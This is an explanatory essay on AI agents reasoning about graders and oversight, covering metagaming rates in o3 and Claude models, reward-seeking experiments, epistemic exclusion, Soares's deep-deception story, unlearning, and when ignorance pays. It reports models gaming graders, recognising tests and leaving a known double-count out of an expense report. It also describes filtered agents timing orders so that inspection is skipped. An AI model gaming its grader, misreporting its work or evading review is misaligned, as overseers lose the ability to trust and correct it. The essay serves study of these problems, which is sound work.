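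Measurements from 2026 give a rough idea of how common such thinking is, which dramatic cases don't show. Some come from real use or safety tests, and others from models partway through reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a grader (a program, another model or a person) scores a model's attempts, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a study with the safety organisation Apollo Research, examined part of the training of the reasoning model o3 that came before any safety training. "Metagaming" means reasoning about scoring or oversight that is not part of the scenario given to the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 looks for signs of such reasoning inside the network as well as in the model's text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes tests by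 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

| Setting | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| o3, tests of alignment, early in the stretch of training | Remarks that this may be a test of alignment | 2% |
| o3, the same tests, late in the stretch | The same | 20.6% |
| OpenAI's internal use of its programming agent | Conversations with metagaming, confirmed by hand | about 0.01% |
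| ChatGPT in public use | Responses with metagaming, confirmed by hand | about 0.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, training | Episodes with internal signs of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's text mentions | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5, AI research tasks | Mentions of a possible test | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, continuing another run | The same | 2.8% |

Each study counted something different, so the rates can't be ranked. The o3 figures are the best evidence of a trend, because they come from one model at different stages of training. OpenAI had not trained it on alignment tests, yet it became about ten times as likely to say that it might be in one. Metagaming in general also became more common in hard engineering tasks. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, since metagaming also grew in a test where the reasoning length stayed roughly constant.

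The model also acted on this reasoning, increasingly searching its working environment for the grader it assumed was there. This is what the argument about instrumentally useful questions predicts, and OpenAI suggests that metagaming is "convergently useful". The link between metagaming and bad behaviour is less clear. In many of the alignment tests, the rate of misaligned actions either rose during this stretch of training or stayed similarly high. But sometimes the reasoning supported good behaviour. In one example, o3 was told not to use code for a calculation, considered using it anyway, and decided against it because somebody might be monitoring.

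Safety training did not reliably remove metagaming. In a test with an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent of samples by the time OpenAI released the model. In another, where a high score would lead to unwelcome consequences for the model, it rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent. In a third, which tested whether the model would falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. OpenAI does not know whether the model in the third test had learned better motives or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

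Anthropic's work on Opus 4.8 shows why the second possibility deserves attention. Its researchers sampled tens of thousands of training episodes and recorded the network's internal activity at 50 random points in each. One AI system translated the recordings into short descriptions, and another judged whether the descriptions were about a grader. The 5 percent in the table is the share of episodes with descriptions judged to be about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's own text had mentioned one. The true rate could be higher, because 50 points are a small part of a long episode, or lower, because either AI system could be wrong. Anthropic does not trust the method to give precise rates. It classed 0.5 percent of all episodes as exploitative, meaning the model seemed to be gaming the grader instead of doing what the task intended, and many of these were probably harmless.

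In one of Anthropic's tests, for example, Opus 5 was auditing expenses and noticed that two overlapping rules would count one receipt twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and mention the overlap. At the same moment, the translated readings were about a grader that might be lenient and probably wouldn't care, though nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total and didn't mention the overlap. We can't tell from one example whether the thought about the grader caused the omission, but someone reading only the model's text would not have known about that thought.

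Opus 5 can also recognise tests far more reliably than it brings them up. When the UK institute showed it pairs of transcripts, one from real use and one imitating it, and asked which was real, it was right 95 percent of the time. When it wasn't asked, it raised the possibility of a test in under 10 percent of runs. The institute attributes the low figure mainly to its more realistic test scenarios, and warns that a model might act on such a suspicion without writing it down. Another explanation is that the model would usually do the same thing in a test as in real use, so it would gain nothing by considering which one it was in.

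### Choice, habit or last resort?

An agent might investigate its grader because it has worked out that doing so would serve its goals. It might also do so out of habit, because similar thoughts preceded high rewards in training, or because it has run out of other ideas. If the agent does this to serve its goals, changing the payoffs should change how often it thinks about the grader. If it does this out of habit, it should also think about graders even when there is no grader and nothing to gain. If it is a last resort, the agent should do it only after other approaches have failed.

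In the BrowseComp case, thinking about the question's origin looks most like a last resort. Opus 4.6 searched normally for a very long time before it turned to this idea, which was one of several it tried. Desperation may also have played a part in the July 2026 incident. METR found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given tasks that were impossible by mistake. But some of these agents did more than search for a solution, and took care not to learn certain facts.

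But models also think about graders when nothing has gone wrong. Early in its training, Opus 4.8 was given the routine task of adding a post to a business's social-media schedule. The instructions did not mention scoring, yet the model listed what "the grader" would probably check, including the discount code and the hashtags. In another task, a user wanted a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. The obvious response was to ask the user about the date, but the model speculated that the grader's clock might be set to an earlier one. Anthropic saw no clear cases of the finished model reasoning openly about graders in this way.

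Habit explains these cases well. Reinforcement learning usually involves a grader, so a model that has been through thousands of graded tasks may assume there is one everywhere. Habit would also explain why the reasoning often does little good. According to *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, o3 often correctly identified a test of alignment, reasoned about it at length, and then chose the misaligned action anyway. In the rare cases of metagaming that OpenAI confirmed in real use, the model showed no sign of knowing it was in real use. Still, reasoning that is useless in real use may have been worth the tokens in training, so habit and past usefulness are hard to separate.

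The best evidence that agents choose what to think about comes from two tests of o3 that differ in one detail. In both, the model learns that it is taking a test and that its score will decide whether OpenAI deploys it. Scoring above a threshold blocks deployment in the first version, while scoring below it blocks deployment in the second. During training, reasoning about the test increased significantly in the first version but not in the second.

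VOI would predict this difference. In the second version, a model should answer well whether its goal is to answer well or to get OpenAI to deploy it, so more thought about the test could not change what it does. In the first version the two goals conflict, and it matters how the test works and who will see the result. A fixed habit of thinking about tests should have appeared in both versions. However, the first version may just seem stranger, because doing well on a test rarely has bad consequences, and that strangeness may make a model talk about tests.

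A further experiment asked whether beliefs about the grader actually change behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward a certain style of code while the developer prefers the opposite style, and the other copy read the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

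$$\text{grader gap}=\mathrm{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

Here *f* is the style. The first term is how often a copy uses the style after reading that the grader (*G*) wants it and the developer (*D*) does not. The second is how often a copy uses it after reading the opposite. If the first copy used the style in 80 percent of programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative for a model that followed the developer's preference and near zero for one that ignored both.

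When Højmark and colleagues applied this method to checkpoints from o3's training, the gap tended to grow during training. Gaps between other authorities, such as the user and the developer, stayed small, so the model was not just becoming more obedient to everyone. The method also passed a check on a model that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had deliberately trained to exploit faulty scoring, which raised the model's grader gap from 33 to 86 points.

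The model's honesty also depended on what it had learned about graders. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool, then found that it could not finish the task without it. The late checkpoint was much more likely to keep its promise if it had learned that graders reward honesty than if it had learned that they reward finishing the task no matter what. The difference was small for the early checkpoint.

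This is hard to explain as a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, because the researchers had only just taught the model what the graders supposedly wanted. The model must have learned something more general in training, roughly to do whatever the grader rewards. But the experiment measures how the model acts on beliefs that researchers gave it, not whether it would look for such facts itself. Højmark and colleagues also don't try to determine whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

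Models sometimes find a way to get a higher score and choose not to use it. Anthropic checked 850 transcripts from tests of Opus 5's dangerous capabilities for signs of deliberate underperformance. In 16 of them, the model had found a way to get more points from the grader but decided not to use it, because it considered this a hack or contrary to the spirit of the task. The check wasn't designed to count the times the model did use such a method, so we can't tell from these 16 cases how often it refuses. But they show that a model able to exploit a grader at least sometimes acts like the second agent in the worked case. That agent would not have pursued the inquiry in the first place, whereas a model often comes across such an opportunity while doing its assigned task.

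## Can an agent be kept from thinking about a topic?

If reasoning about graders and overseers can raise an agent's score, developers may prefer an agent that never thinks about them. Safety researchers have proposed such limits since at least 2015, but they disagree about whether a capable problem-solver would stay within them.

### Leaving a gap in the agent's picture of the world

*Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a hypothetical limit that stops an AI from modelling some part of the world, or allows it only a deliberately crude model. If the AI can revise its own design, it must also not want a better model of that part, or it might remove the limit.

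Keeping an agent from thinking about a topic is hard because most facts are connected to many others. Yudkowsky asks how anyone could build an AI that predicts everything well except what is in your basement. Suppose the basement holds a freezer. An AI that predicts your electricity bill will find that the appliances upstairs don't account for all of it, and will add a correction. As more bills arrive, the correction will start to rise and fall as a freezer's power use does, so the AI will in effect have a model of the freezer.

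Mathematics has the same problem. A mathematician who must never learn whether 333 is prime can't multiply 3 by 111. She also can't add up the digits of 333, because they make 9 and any number whose digits add up to 9 is divisible by 9. Hiding this one fact would mean forbidding a good deal of ordinary arithmetic. Yudkowsky adds that an exclusion may not need to be perfect, since most practical reasons for having one would allow some leakage.

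Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, a companion entry on a wiki of technical ideas, applies the proposal to minds. A "genie" here is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its users, and "behaviorist" refers to the psychologists who declined to discuss what happens inside people's heads. The AI would understand materials and machines in full detail but would have only simple, approved models of people and other AIs. This is meant to prevent four things:

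- "mindcrime", in which the AI models a person in so much detail that the model can itself suffer
- deceiving or manipulating its programmers
- repeatedly improving its own design
- reasoning about hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe, which might influence it through that reasoning.

An AI kept from modeling people would lose most of its ability to work out what its users want, and could contribute little to research on minds, including AI safety research. The restriction would also be difficult to enforce, because developers would need to detect every attempt to model a person or things that people affect, such as traffic or prices. Alternatively, human monitors could approve each new subject before the AI takes it up. In an example from Arbital, an AI opens a new subject every second. If each check took a minute, sixty monitors would have to be working at all times.

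In a comment on the Arbital entry, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubted that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety. He also thought that an AI that became dangerous as soon as it started thinking about people must have a deeper fault that would show up elsewhere. The second point seems right about manipulation but is less convincing about mindcrime, since an AI with good intentions might build a suffering model without realising it.

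An AI could start thinking about distant superintelligences through reasoning alone, even though they look like the easiest subject to exclude. Nobody has seen any aliens, so leaving them out should not disturb the rest of the AI's model. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that excluding these beings is possible, but less practical than building an AI that can think about them without being exploited by them.

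### Machines that do not model people

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) argues for more research on AI systems that work without a model of what people want, approve of or do, mainly because people could audit the output of such systems more reliably. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and people inspect the design before building it. If the AI knows a lot about transit and little about people, a design that looks good to the inspectors probably is good. If the AI also knows what convinces inspectors, it may have produced a bad design that looks good.

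Suppose, for illustration, that half of the AI's designs are good, and that inspectors approve 90 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. An approved design is then 90 percent likely to be good. If the AI learns to make bad designs look as convincing as good ones, inspectors will approve 90 percent of both. An approved design will then be only 50 percent likely to be good, the same as before the inspection.

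Keeping an AI ignorant of people would also limit the harm from programming errors. If a bug made an AI pursue the opposite of its goal, the result would be much worse if that goal were built from human preferences than if it were about solving puzzles. Outsiders could also try to coerce an AI whose goals faithfully reflect human values by threatening things people care about.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that an AI kept from thinking about people is hard to use. People have to tell it what to do, which is difficult without relying on its understanding of what they mean. Even an abstract puzzle contains clues about whoever wrote it. Human oversight also teaches an AI about people, especially if the overseers judge its reasoning as well as its results. Still, some valuable work, such as AlphaFold's prediction of protein shapes, needs little knowledge of people.

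This advice comes too late for today's agents, because their underlying models learned from enormous amounts of human writing. Kumar and Garrabrant expected training on human writing to produce models of humans far more readily than training in an artificial world. Developers can still try to train an agent to avoid particular thoughts about people, such as how to deceive them.

### How permitted steps reach a forbidden conclusion

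*Deep Deceptiveness* (Soares, 2023) argues that such training could work on a weak agent and then fail as the agent became more capable. If deceiving its operators would help an agent reach its goal, that is a fact about the world, and filtering the agent's thoughts doesn't change it. A general problem-solver is good at finding and using such facts.

He illustrates this with an AI that sends instructions to a biology laboratory. Training gave it a mechanism that shuts down any thought leading towards deception, including thoughts about the operators who review its instructions. The AI notices that longer instructions bring longer delays. It has no memory of the operators rejecting anything, because its designers did not want interruptions to influence what it learned. It therefore extrapolates from the delays alone and concludes that a very long set of instructions might lock up the laboratory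 for 200 years.

The AI looks for a pattern in the delays. When the pattern begins to point to the operators, the filter cuts off the thought. A monitoring process detects the stall and tries translating the problem into an abstract form and solving it there, a method that has helped with other problems. The operators become points in a network, each with a number for how carefully that operator checks. An ordinary search then finds the best plan, which is to send a dozen small requests first and the long one on a particular weekday.

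This plan gets around the review, although no single step looked deceptive. Developers could extend the filter to abstract networks, but that might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or route network traffic. In the story, the AI then translates the solution back into its original terms. It finds that it had all the necessary knowledge, and starts to investigate why certain thoughts don't run normally.

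Soares calls the story fanciful and doesn't expect a real AI to follow these steps. He claims that an AI able to solve hard problems must have some set of general methods, which can combine in ways nobody has checked. Mark Xu, a researcher who commented on a draft, asked why the AI would use something as elaborate as a network search instead of something more mundane. I think a mundane route would strengthen the argument, because less capable systems could find it.

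An agent can also mislead people without thinking at all. *thoughts on solving deep deception* discusses evolving organisms that misled their overseer because selection favoured replication and his measurements didn't quite capture what he cared about. It suggests that the deception was more a property of the environment and the overseer than of the organisms.

### A filter is different from a lack of interest

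Suppose an agent sends orders to a workshop and loses one point for each day of delay. An inspector reads every order before work begins, except short orders on Fridays. One version of the agent has a filter that blocks every thought about the inspector. The other has no filter, but loses 20 points if work begins without inspection.

| Plan | Days of delay | Inspected? | Score with the filter | Score if the agent values inspection |
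|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long order | 5 | Yes | −5 | −5 |
| Short orders on Tuesday | 3 | Yes | −3 | −3 |
| Short orders on Friday | 0 | No | 0 | −20 |

The filtered agent can study the record of delays, see that short orders go fastest on Fridays, and choose the Friday plan. It avoids inspection without thinking about an inspector. The other agent chooses Tuesday, but it has to be able to think about the inspector to tell which of the two faster plans skips the inspection. A filter can therefore take away knowledge that a well-meaning agent needs.

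A filter makes some computations harder or impossible, but it doesn't change how much the agent would benefit from their conclusion. Any other route to that conclusion still has a high value of computation (VOC). If the agent values inspection, it no longer benefits from the conclusion, so no route to it is worth pursuing.

A filter that catches nearly every route to a topic may still fail to keep an agent from thinking about it. If the filter has a 99 percent chance of catching each route independently, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10 percent for ten routes and about 63 percent for a hundred. These figures are probably too high, because real routes resemble one another and a filter that catches one will often catch the next. But an agent with more general methods has more routes to try.

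### Values that steer the search

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that the danger depends on how an agent uses its values when it plans. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard or about getting a high rating from her. If he wants only the rating, he has reason to look for flaws in her judgment. He may find, for instance, that plans involving the gym teacher get better ratings because she has a crush on the teacher. A boy who cares about working hard has no reason to look for these flaws, since exploiting them would not get any work done.

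The boy's values also affect what he thinks about. In one of Turner's stories, the boy who cares about working hard hears his friends discussing a video game before class. He predicts that the conversation will leave him daydreaming through mathematics, so he walks away. Similarly, an AI that cares about making diamonds could predict that imagining a highly persuasive argument for a bad plan might fool it and lead to fewer diamonds, which would give it a reason not to start imagining one.

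Turner contrasts this with an agent that rates every possible plan and picks the one with the highest rating. Like an agent choosing between questions by noisy estimates of their value, it tends to pick an option that it has overrated. If all the plans are equally good and the rating errors follow a bell curve, the highest-rated of five plans is overrated by about 1.2 standard deviations on average, and the highest-rated of a million by about 4.9. A very wide search therefore tends to find the agent's worst errors of judgment, even if the agent isn't looking for them.

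This argument is about agents fooling themselves, so it does not fully answer Soares. An AI that cares only about diamonds has good reason to protect its own judgment, but it may have equally good reason to deceive its operators. Its idea of a diamond may also differ from theirs, so a plan they regard as a trick could seem to the AI like a clever way to get what it wants.

The argument helps more if honesty is one of the values that guide the agent's planning. The agent would then look for signs that a plan might mislead someone, much as it looks for signs that the plan might fail. Punishing deceptive thoughts may not teach the agent to value honesty. If the agent learns to avoid thoughts about deception, it may also avoid asking whether its own plan is deceptive.

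An agent with a strong goal might treat its honesty as an obstacle and remove it, but this isn't inevitable. Suppose an agent divides ten hours between goals *A* and *B* to maximise log *A* + log *B*, where *A* and *B* are the hours each goal gets. The best division is five hours each. Abandoning *B* would leave it with zero hours, which gives the worst possible score by the agent's present standard, so the agent has no reason to drop that goal. Nobody has shown that ordinary training reliably produces a balance like this between honesty and success at a task.

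Soares and Turner also picture planning differently. In Soares's story, the agent uses powerful general methods to search for anything that advances its current objective, and the restriction is not part of those methods. Turner's agent improves a plan a little at a time, considers a few changes at each step, and can predict where a line of thought leads before following it. A reasoning model working alone looks more like Turner's agent, because it considers few plans, but a harness that runs hundreds of helpers searches much more widely. A single model can also start considering new things if it keeps trying. After hundreds of failed searches, Claude Opus 4.6 turned to the source of a BrowseComp question. That resembles the stalled search in Soares's story, although nobody had trained the model to avoid the subject.

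### Do removed facts stay removed?

Language models can sometimes infer a fact that their training data never states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), which is close to a test of Yudkowsky's basement, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues trained models on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code. A model could then say that the unknown city was Paris and answer other questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. A few distances are enough to locate a city, so the information was still in the data after the name was removed. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated patterns.

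Removing a subject from the training data works better when the remaining data contains fewer traces of it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered texts about dangerous biology out of their models' training data. The models resisted later attempts to teach them the material, even with 300 million tokens of relevant text, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use the missing information when it appeared in their prompt. An agent that can search the web might therefore find what its developers removed.

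Removing knowledge after training seems to be less secure. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) examined models after a procedure meant to erase hazardous knowledge. Further training on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities. At least with that procedure, much of the knowledge must still have been in the network.

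These results suggest that developers can more easily keep an agent from learning a specialised laboratory method than from learning that somebody reviews its work. Few other texts reveal the method's details. But a reviewer affects when work is delayed or corrected and which requests succeed, so an agent can infer from its ordinary work that one exists.

### Can a model avoid a thought when told to?

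In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude models can control their internal activity. He asked them to write out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". As they wrote, he measured how strongly the pattern of activity associated with the word appeared inside the network.

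The pattern was stronger when the models were told to think about the word, so they had some control. But it was still stronger than normal when they were told not to, much as people struggle not to think of a white bear. In the most capable models, the pattern faded by the network's last layers, which are closest to the output. As Opus 5's expense audit also suggested, a concept can be active inside a model without any sign of it in the model's text.

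This is weak evidence about trained exclusions, because the instruction mentioned the word, whereas a model with a trained exclusion might never be reminded of the forbidden subject. A concept can also be active without the model using it in a plan. Still, the experiment gives developers reason not to rely on a prompt that tells an agent not to think about its overseers. Training that penalises the thoughts overseers can see may also fail, by hiding those thoughts without removing them.

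### Removing the advantage

One solution Soares sees is for developers to understand the agent's thinking well enough to notice when harmless methods begin to combine into deception. He suggests approving in advance the domains the agent may think in, and having experts review any new combination of methods that suddenly makes success look more likely. This has the same staffing problem as approving every subject a behaviorist genie thinks about.

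The alternative is to make deception useless, so that an agent could consider it freely and conclude that it wouldn't help. In the workshop example, the developers could stop counting inspection time as delay. All three plans would then score zero for the filtered agent, so it would have no reason to prefer Fridays. But if the inspector also rejects bad orders, the agent can still gain by avoiding inspection. The developers could compensate it for every rejection, but then it would have no reason to write orders that deserve approval.

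## When is an agent better off not knowing?

A filter keeps an agent ignorant of something it could use, but an agent can also have its own reasons to stay ignorant. This seems odd, because it could always learn a fact and then disregard it. In 1967 I. J. Good proved a theorem that supports this intuition. For a single agent that maximises its expected result, free information never makes a decision worse in expectation, and makes it better if there is any chance that the information will change the decision.

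Strategic ignorance means declining to learn or compute something because knowing it would leave the agent worse off. It can make sense only when one of the theorem's conditions fails.

### The proof and its conditions

In the earlier choice between actions A and B, learning B's value first raised the average result from 10 to 13, because the agent could pick a different action in each case. If *e<sub>k</sub>* stands for each thing the agent might learn, the general rule is

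$$\max_{a}\sum_k P(e_k)\,EU(a\mid e_k)\;\le\;\sum_k P(e_k)\,\max_{a}EU(a\mid e_k)$$

The left side is the expected result of the best single action, and the right side is the expected result of choosing the best action after each finding. The informed agent could still take the same action every time, so it can't do worse. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxes. A government that wants to maximize total after-tax income does at least as well by choosing the best tax scheme for each state as by imposing one scheme on the whole country.

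Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, shows that the theorem also applies to thinking without an experiment or outside evidence, as long as the agent trusts the process by which its beliefs will change. For example, if the agent supposes that more thought would leave it 80 percent confident of a claim, it should be 80 percent confident of that claim under that supposition. Thinking that meets this standard and uses no time or other resources can't lower the agent's expected result.

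The proof relies on several conditions:

- Learning costs nothing in money, time, computation or missed opportunities.
- Learning changes only the agent's beliefs. The world, other people's behaviour and the value of each action stay as they were.
- The agent is certain that it will interpret the evidence correctly and then choose well.
- The evidence tells the agent exactly which of several non-overlapping answers is true.
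- The agent judges actions by the average result they would cause.

Skyrms illustrates the second condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until it is needed. He makes sure it is dry by lighting it, so he can't use it when the time comes.

### When evidence takes effort to read

The first condition almost never holds exactly. In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011), the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass describe an agent that has to guess a yes-or-no fact from a series of clues and loses a little for each clue it reads. As in the stopping-time model, the agent eventually stops reading and ignores the remaining clues.

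Suppose each clue is right 70 percent of the time, a correct guess earns 1 point, and reading a clue subtracts 0.02 points. An agent that goes with the majority of the clues will be right 78 percent of the time after reading three and 84 percent after five. Reading two more would raise this to 87 percent, but the gain would be slightly less than the 0.04 points subtracted for reading them. The agent should therefore plan to read five clues, even if a hundred are available.

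Stopping early can make two sensible agents disagree permanently. Suppose each stops reading once one side leads by two clues, and one has already seen a clue for "no" while the other has seen a clue for "yes". Both then start on the same sequence of new clues, one for "no" followed by four for "yes". The first agent stops after one new clue, convinced of "no". The second stops after three, convinced of "yes". Halpern and Pass use this mechanism to explain why people put too much weight on first impressions. It would also give anyone who controls the order of an AI agent's search results some control over its conclusions.

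### When looking misleads

Some counterexamples depend on how evidence works. Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with no markings and a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions, numbered from 0 to 59. A glance shows where the hand is to within one position. Someone offers two bets, one that the number is odd and one that it is even. Each costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. A person who doesn't look gives each bet a 50% chance of winning, and so should decline both. But if the hand points to 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities, and two of those three are even. A person who treats them as equally likely will bet on even and lose. A glance favors the losing bet in this way at every position, so looking leads to a certain loss of 60 cents instead of no loss.

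The case works only if the person cannot tell exactly what the glance has shown. It also fails if the glance makes the middle position seem much more likely than the others, as one might expect. Ahmed and Salow reply that a person could be accurate to within one position and still guess the exact one only a third of the time. They argue that the theorem depends on facts about perception that nobody thought it needed. They add that someone who dislikes variable results as well as low average results may also reasonably refuse free information.

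Other counterexamples involve predictors. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, by Schwarz, describes a psychologist who predicts which of two boxes you would pick without any evidence and puts a dollar in that box. Someone then offers you a note that names the right box with 90 percent reliability. You will get the dollar if you ignore the note, but if you read it, you will follow it, and your expected winnings drop to 90 cents. Reading the note hurts you because it can change your choice, and the psychologist placed the dollar in the box you would have picked without it. AI agents may face similar situations, because developers can run copies of an agent beforehand and build a system around what the copies do.

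Skyrms shows that the theorem also fails under evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it is evidence of rather than by what it causes. In his version of Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or with an open box containing $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if a good predictor expected you to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. An agent using evidential decision theory takes only the closed box, because doing so is evidence that the million is there. If the agent could look inside first, it would take both boxes whatever it saw, so it refuses to look because taking both would be evidence that the closed box was empty.

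### When other agents respond to what you know

The theorem is about one agent facing a world that doesn't react. Suppose a rival threatens to do an agent 20 points of damage unless it hands over 5, and that the rival would lose 2 points by carrying out the threat. An agent that hears the threat loses least by handing over the 5. But if everyone knows that the agent can't receive messages, the rival has nothing to gain from a threat and won't make one, so the agent keeps its 5 points. This works only if the rival knows that the agent is unreachable. Otherwise, the rival might send the threat and then carry it out. An unreachable agent will also miss useful warnings and offers.

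Ignorance can also help two agents cooperate. In *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), Halpern and Pass study the prisoner's dilemma played for a fixed number of rounds. In each round, both players get 3 if they cooperate and −3 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets −5. In the last round nobody can retaliate, so both players should defect. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Players who can compute without limit or penalty therefore defect every time and lose 3 per round.

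Now suppose that using memory slightly lowers a player's score. A strategy called tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. A player can beat it by defecting in the last round, which gains 2 points but requires keeping track of the rounds. Halpern and Pass assume that later rewards count for less than early ones. If each round counts for 95 percent as much as the one before, those 2 points are worth only about 0.012 at the start of a 100-round game. If keeping count lowers a player's score by more than that, neither player has a reason to do it, and each benefits from the other not counting because both can then earn 3 points per round by cooperating.

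In most game theory, the rules fix what a player knows at each point. But Halpern and Pass, in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2014), point out that when players are programs, a player's choice of program determines what it will know. A player can therefore choose ignorance in advance, for example by choosing a program that doesn't keep count.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists reasons why people leave gaps in contracts on purpose. One is that if a contract covered every contingency, each side would spend effort studying unlikely events to gain at the other's expense. This effort moves money between the parties without creating any, so both may prefer an incomplete contract that makes it pointless. Two companies whose AI agents negotiate with each other could have the same reason to limit how long the agents think.

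### Racing to commit

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a worse situation, in which agents have reason to commit before they have learned or thought much. Kokotajlo's example is the game of chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other driver must then swerve or crash. This works only if the other driver sees it, so a driver who commits before finding out what the other has done can't be forced to swerve in this way.

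Kokotajlo considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. They give in to commitments they know about, since fighting would be worse for them, and they make threats whenever they expect the other side to give in. An agent that thinks for longer may work out that its rival has already committed, and will then give in. If it had committed before working this out, the rival might have given in instead. The extra thinking has a negative value of computation (VOC) even if it uses no resources.

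The danger is that both sides commit at once. *The Commitment Races problem* describes a hypothetical case in which two advanced AI systems each commit, after a little thought, to punishing anyone who bullies them. Their ideas of a fair division differ slightly, so each sees the other's reasonable request as bullying. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into a war that neither wanted.

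One objection is that intelligent agents would see this coming and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo answers that they will want to think first, but that the advantage of moving early will make them commit too soon. Another objection is that brutal threats are rare among people. He replies that software can change its own code to bind itself far more firmly than people can, and that others may find its commitments easier to believe. He isn't certain the problem is large.

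The pressure to commit early depends largely on how well agents can inspect or predict one another. A commitment that nobody can verify has little influence, so the pressure should be weak among agents that see only each other's messages and stronger among agents that can read each other's code. Even in the second case, the agents would do better to commit to a procedure for settling disagreements about fairness than to a fixed demand, although they would have to agree on the procedure.

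### When a later self would misuse the knowledge

Good's proof assumes that the agent trusts its future self. Skyrms gives two cases where it shouldn't. In one, a villain is about to put a worm in your brain that will make you believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. In the other, you will understand the result perfectly and then deliberately choose the worst action. In both cases you would do better to skip the experiment.

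An agent that browses the web faces the first problem in practice, because a page can contain instructions written to hijack it. If the agent expects to follow those instructions once it has read them, it has good reason not to open the page, however useful the rest might be. Turner's hypothetical AI protects itself in the same way when it avoids imagining a persuasive argument for a bad plan.

A future self that reasons well can also be a problem if it has different priorities. The economists Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti analysed this in 2000 for people who give too much weight to immediate pleasure. Someone with a vague fear of a habit may avoid it, but might take it up after learning that the risk is moderate. If in calmer moments they think even a moderate risk is too high, they may prefer not to find out how large the risk is.

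The same thing can happen when one AI agent hands work to another. Suppose a controller gives a programming job to a helper that counts only half of any later repair time. A shortcut would save 6 hours now and create either 8 or 20 hours of repairs, with equal probability. The controller counts all the hours, so it would always reject the shortcut. A test that takes no time would show how long the repairs would take.

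| What the helper knows | Repair hours as the helper counts them | Does it take the shortcut? | Net hours, as the controller counts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the odds | 7 | No | 0 |
| Repairs will take 8 hours | 4 | Yes | −2 |
| Repairs will take 20 hours | 10 | No | 0 |

If the helper runs the test, in half of cases it takes a shortcut that wastes 2 hours, for an average loss of 1 hour. The controller should therefore keep the helper from running the test, although fixing how the helper counts repairs would be better. An agent's own later steps can cause the same problem as the helper if its priorities shift during a long job, for instance because it becomes more eager to finish.

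### When blame depends on knowledge

Schwarz describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography, but only while she doesn't know who committed the crime. If she learns the ending, even without any effort, the novel loses its appeal and she is left with the biography. Knowledge can also make an agent's options less valuable by increasing the blame attached to them, because people often judge a harmful action more harshly if whoever did it knew about the harm.

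Suppose that an action gives an agent a reward of 10 but has a 30 percent chance of breaking a rule, which carries a penalty of 20. Declining to act gives a reward of 0. The agent can check beforehand, with no loss of reward, whether the action would break the rule. If it would, acting would yield 10 − 20 = −10 under either policy in the table, so the agent declines. An agent that checks therefore acts 70 percent of the time and receives an average reward of 7.

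| What the developer punishes | Act without checking | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| Only knowing violations | 10 | 7 |
| All violations | 4 | 7 |

If only knowing violations count, the check lowers the agent's expected result by 3, so the agent should refuse the information even though it is free and accurate. If all violations count, the same check raises the expected result by 3.

The difference also matters to the people the rule protects. If each violation does them 20 points of harm, an unchecked action does them 6 points of harm on average, while the agent gains 3 points by staying ignorant.

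People sometimes exploit this kind of gap. In a 2007 experiment, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang let participants choose how much money they and another person would receive. Many passed up a free chance to find out whether the option that paid them more would leave the other person with less. The researchers called this "moral wiggle room".

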